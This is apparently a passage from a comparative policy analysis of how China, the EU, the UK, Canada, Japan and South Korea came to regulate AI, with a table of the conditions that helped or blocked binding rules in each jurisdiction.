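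China's AI rules are mainly about what models say, who sees it and whether the state can control it. They give less attention to the catastrophic risks that American and European safety frameworks cover. On those risks, Chinese developers have relied more on pledges, including safety commitments that 17 companies signed through an industry alliance in December 2024.

Bargaining took place even without an open contest. The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI measures required generated content to be true and accurate. Companies and academics criticised the draft, and other government agencies wanted the industry to grow. After a public consultation, the final version asked companies to take effective steps towards accuracy and exempted models that they do not offer to the public. The influence of these groups is visible only in the changes to the text, because the officials who made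 those changes did not have to explain them or vote in public.

China also shows that a binding rule does not require a divided industry or a focusing event. A government that can issue such a rule by itself and sees its own interests at stake does not need a reform coalition.

### The cases side by side

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Condition that helped | Condition that was missing |
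|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding duties, with fines since August 2026 | A bill already under way and a Parliament that insisted | Agreement among the largest governments |
| UK | No frontier AI statute | Large majority and a manifesto promise | A draft, and ministers who gave it priority |
| Canada | Bill died in January 2025 | A bill already under way | A majority, and supporters who agreed on the text |
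| Japan | Promotion law without penalties | A proposal from within the governing party | Organised pressure for binding duties |
| South Korea | Binding law with small fines | Agreement between the main parties | Pressure for strong penalties |
| China | Binding agency rules, mostly on content | A regulator that can act alone | A public contest over the rules |

A supporter inside government who is willing to spend time on a rule seems to matter in all six cases. That is less informative than it sounds, because when a government passes nothing, it is easy to conclude afterwards that it was not committed enough. The table is more useful for showing what was not enough to pass a law, such as a secure majority in Britain or an early draft in Canada.

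### Where the political systems get in the way

In the United States, opponents usually fight a bill after someone has introduced it, so researchers can count amendments, votes and vetoes. In Britain and Japan, most of the conflict happens before the government publishes a bill. The small number of defeated AI bills in those countries is therefore a poor measure of how strong the opposition was.

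The role of a divided industry is even harder to compare across jurisdictions. Most frontier developers are American. In California they can fund candidates and threaten to move jobs elsewhere, but in South Korea or Canada they depend more on trade pressure, promises of investment and local partners. A split between OpenAI and Meta that might change a vote in Illinois could go unnoticed in Japan. In China, a company's public support for a rule may reflect its dependence on the state, and a "voluntary" commitment may not be voluntary in the sense used elsewhere.

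Like the American states, these countries influence one another. Britain's ministers were paying attention to the US government, and Korean legislators could refer to the EU's text. A company that already complies with the European code also loses less if another country copies it.

Timing also makes these cases hard to compare. The EU settled the main terms of its AI Act in 2023, when governments and companies were competing to sound concerned about safety. Britain and Japan made their decisions in 2025, when most governments were competing for investment. If Britain had published a bill in 2023, or the EU had started work on its Act in 2025, the results might have been reversed without any change in either political system.
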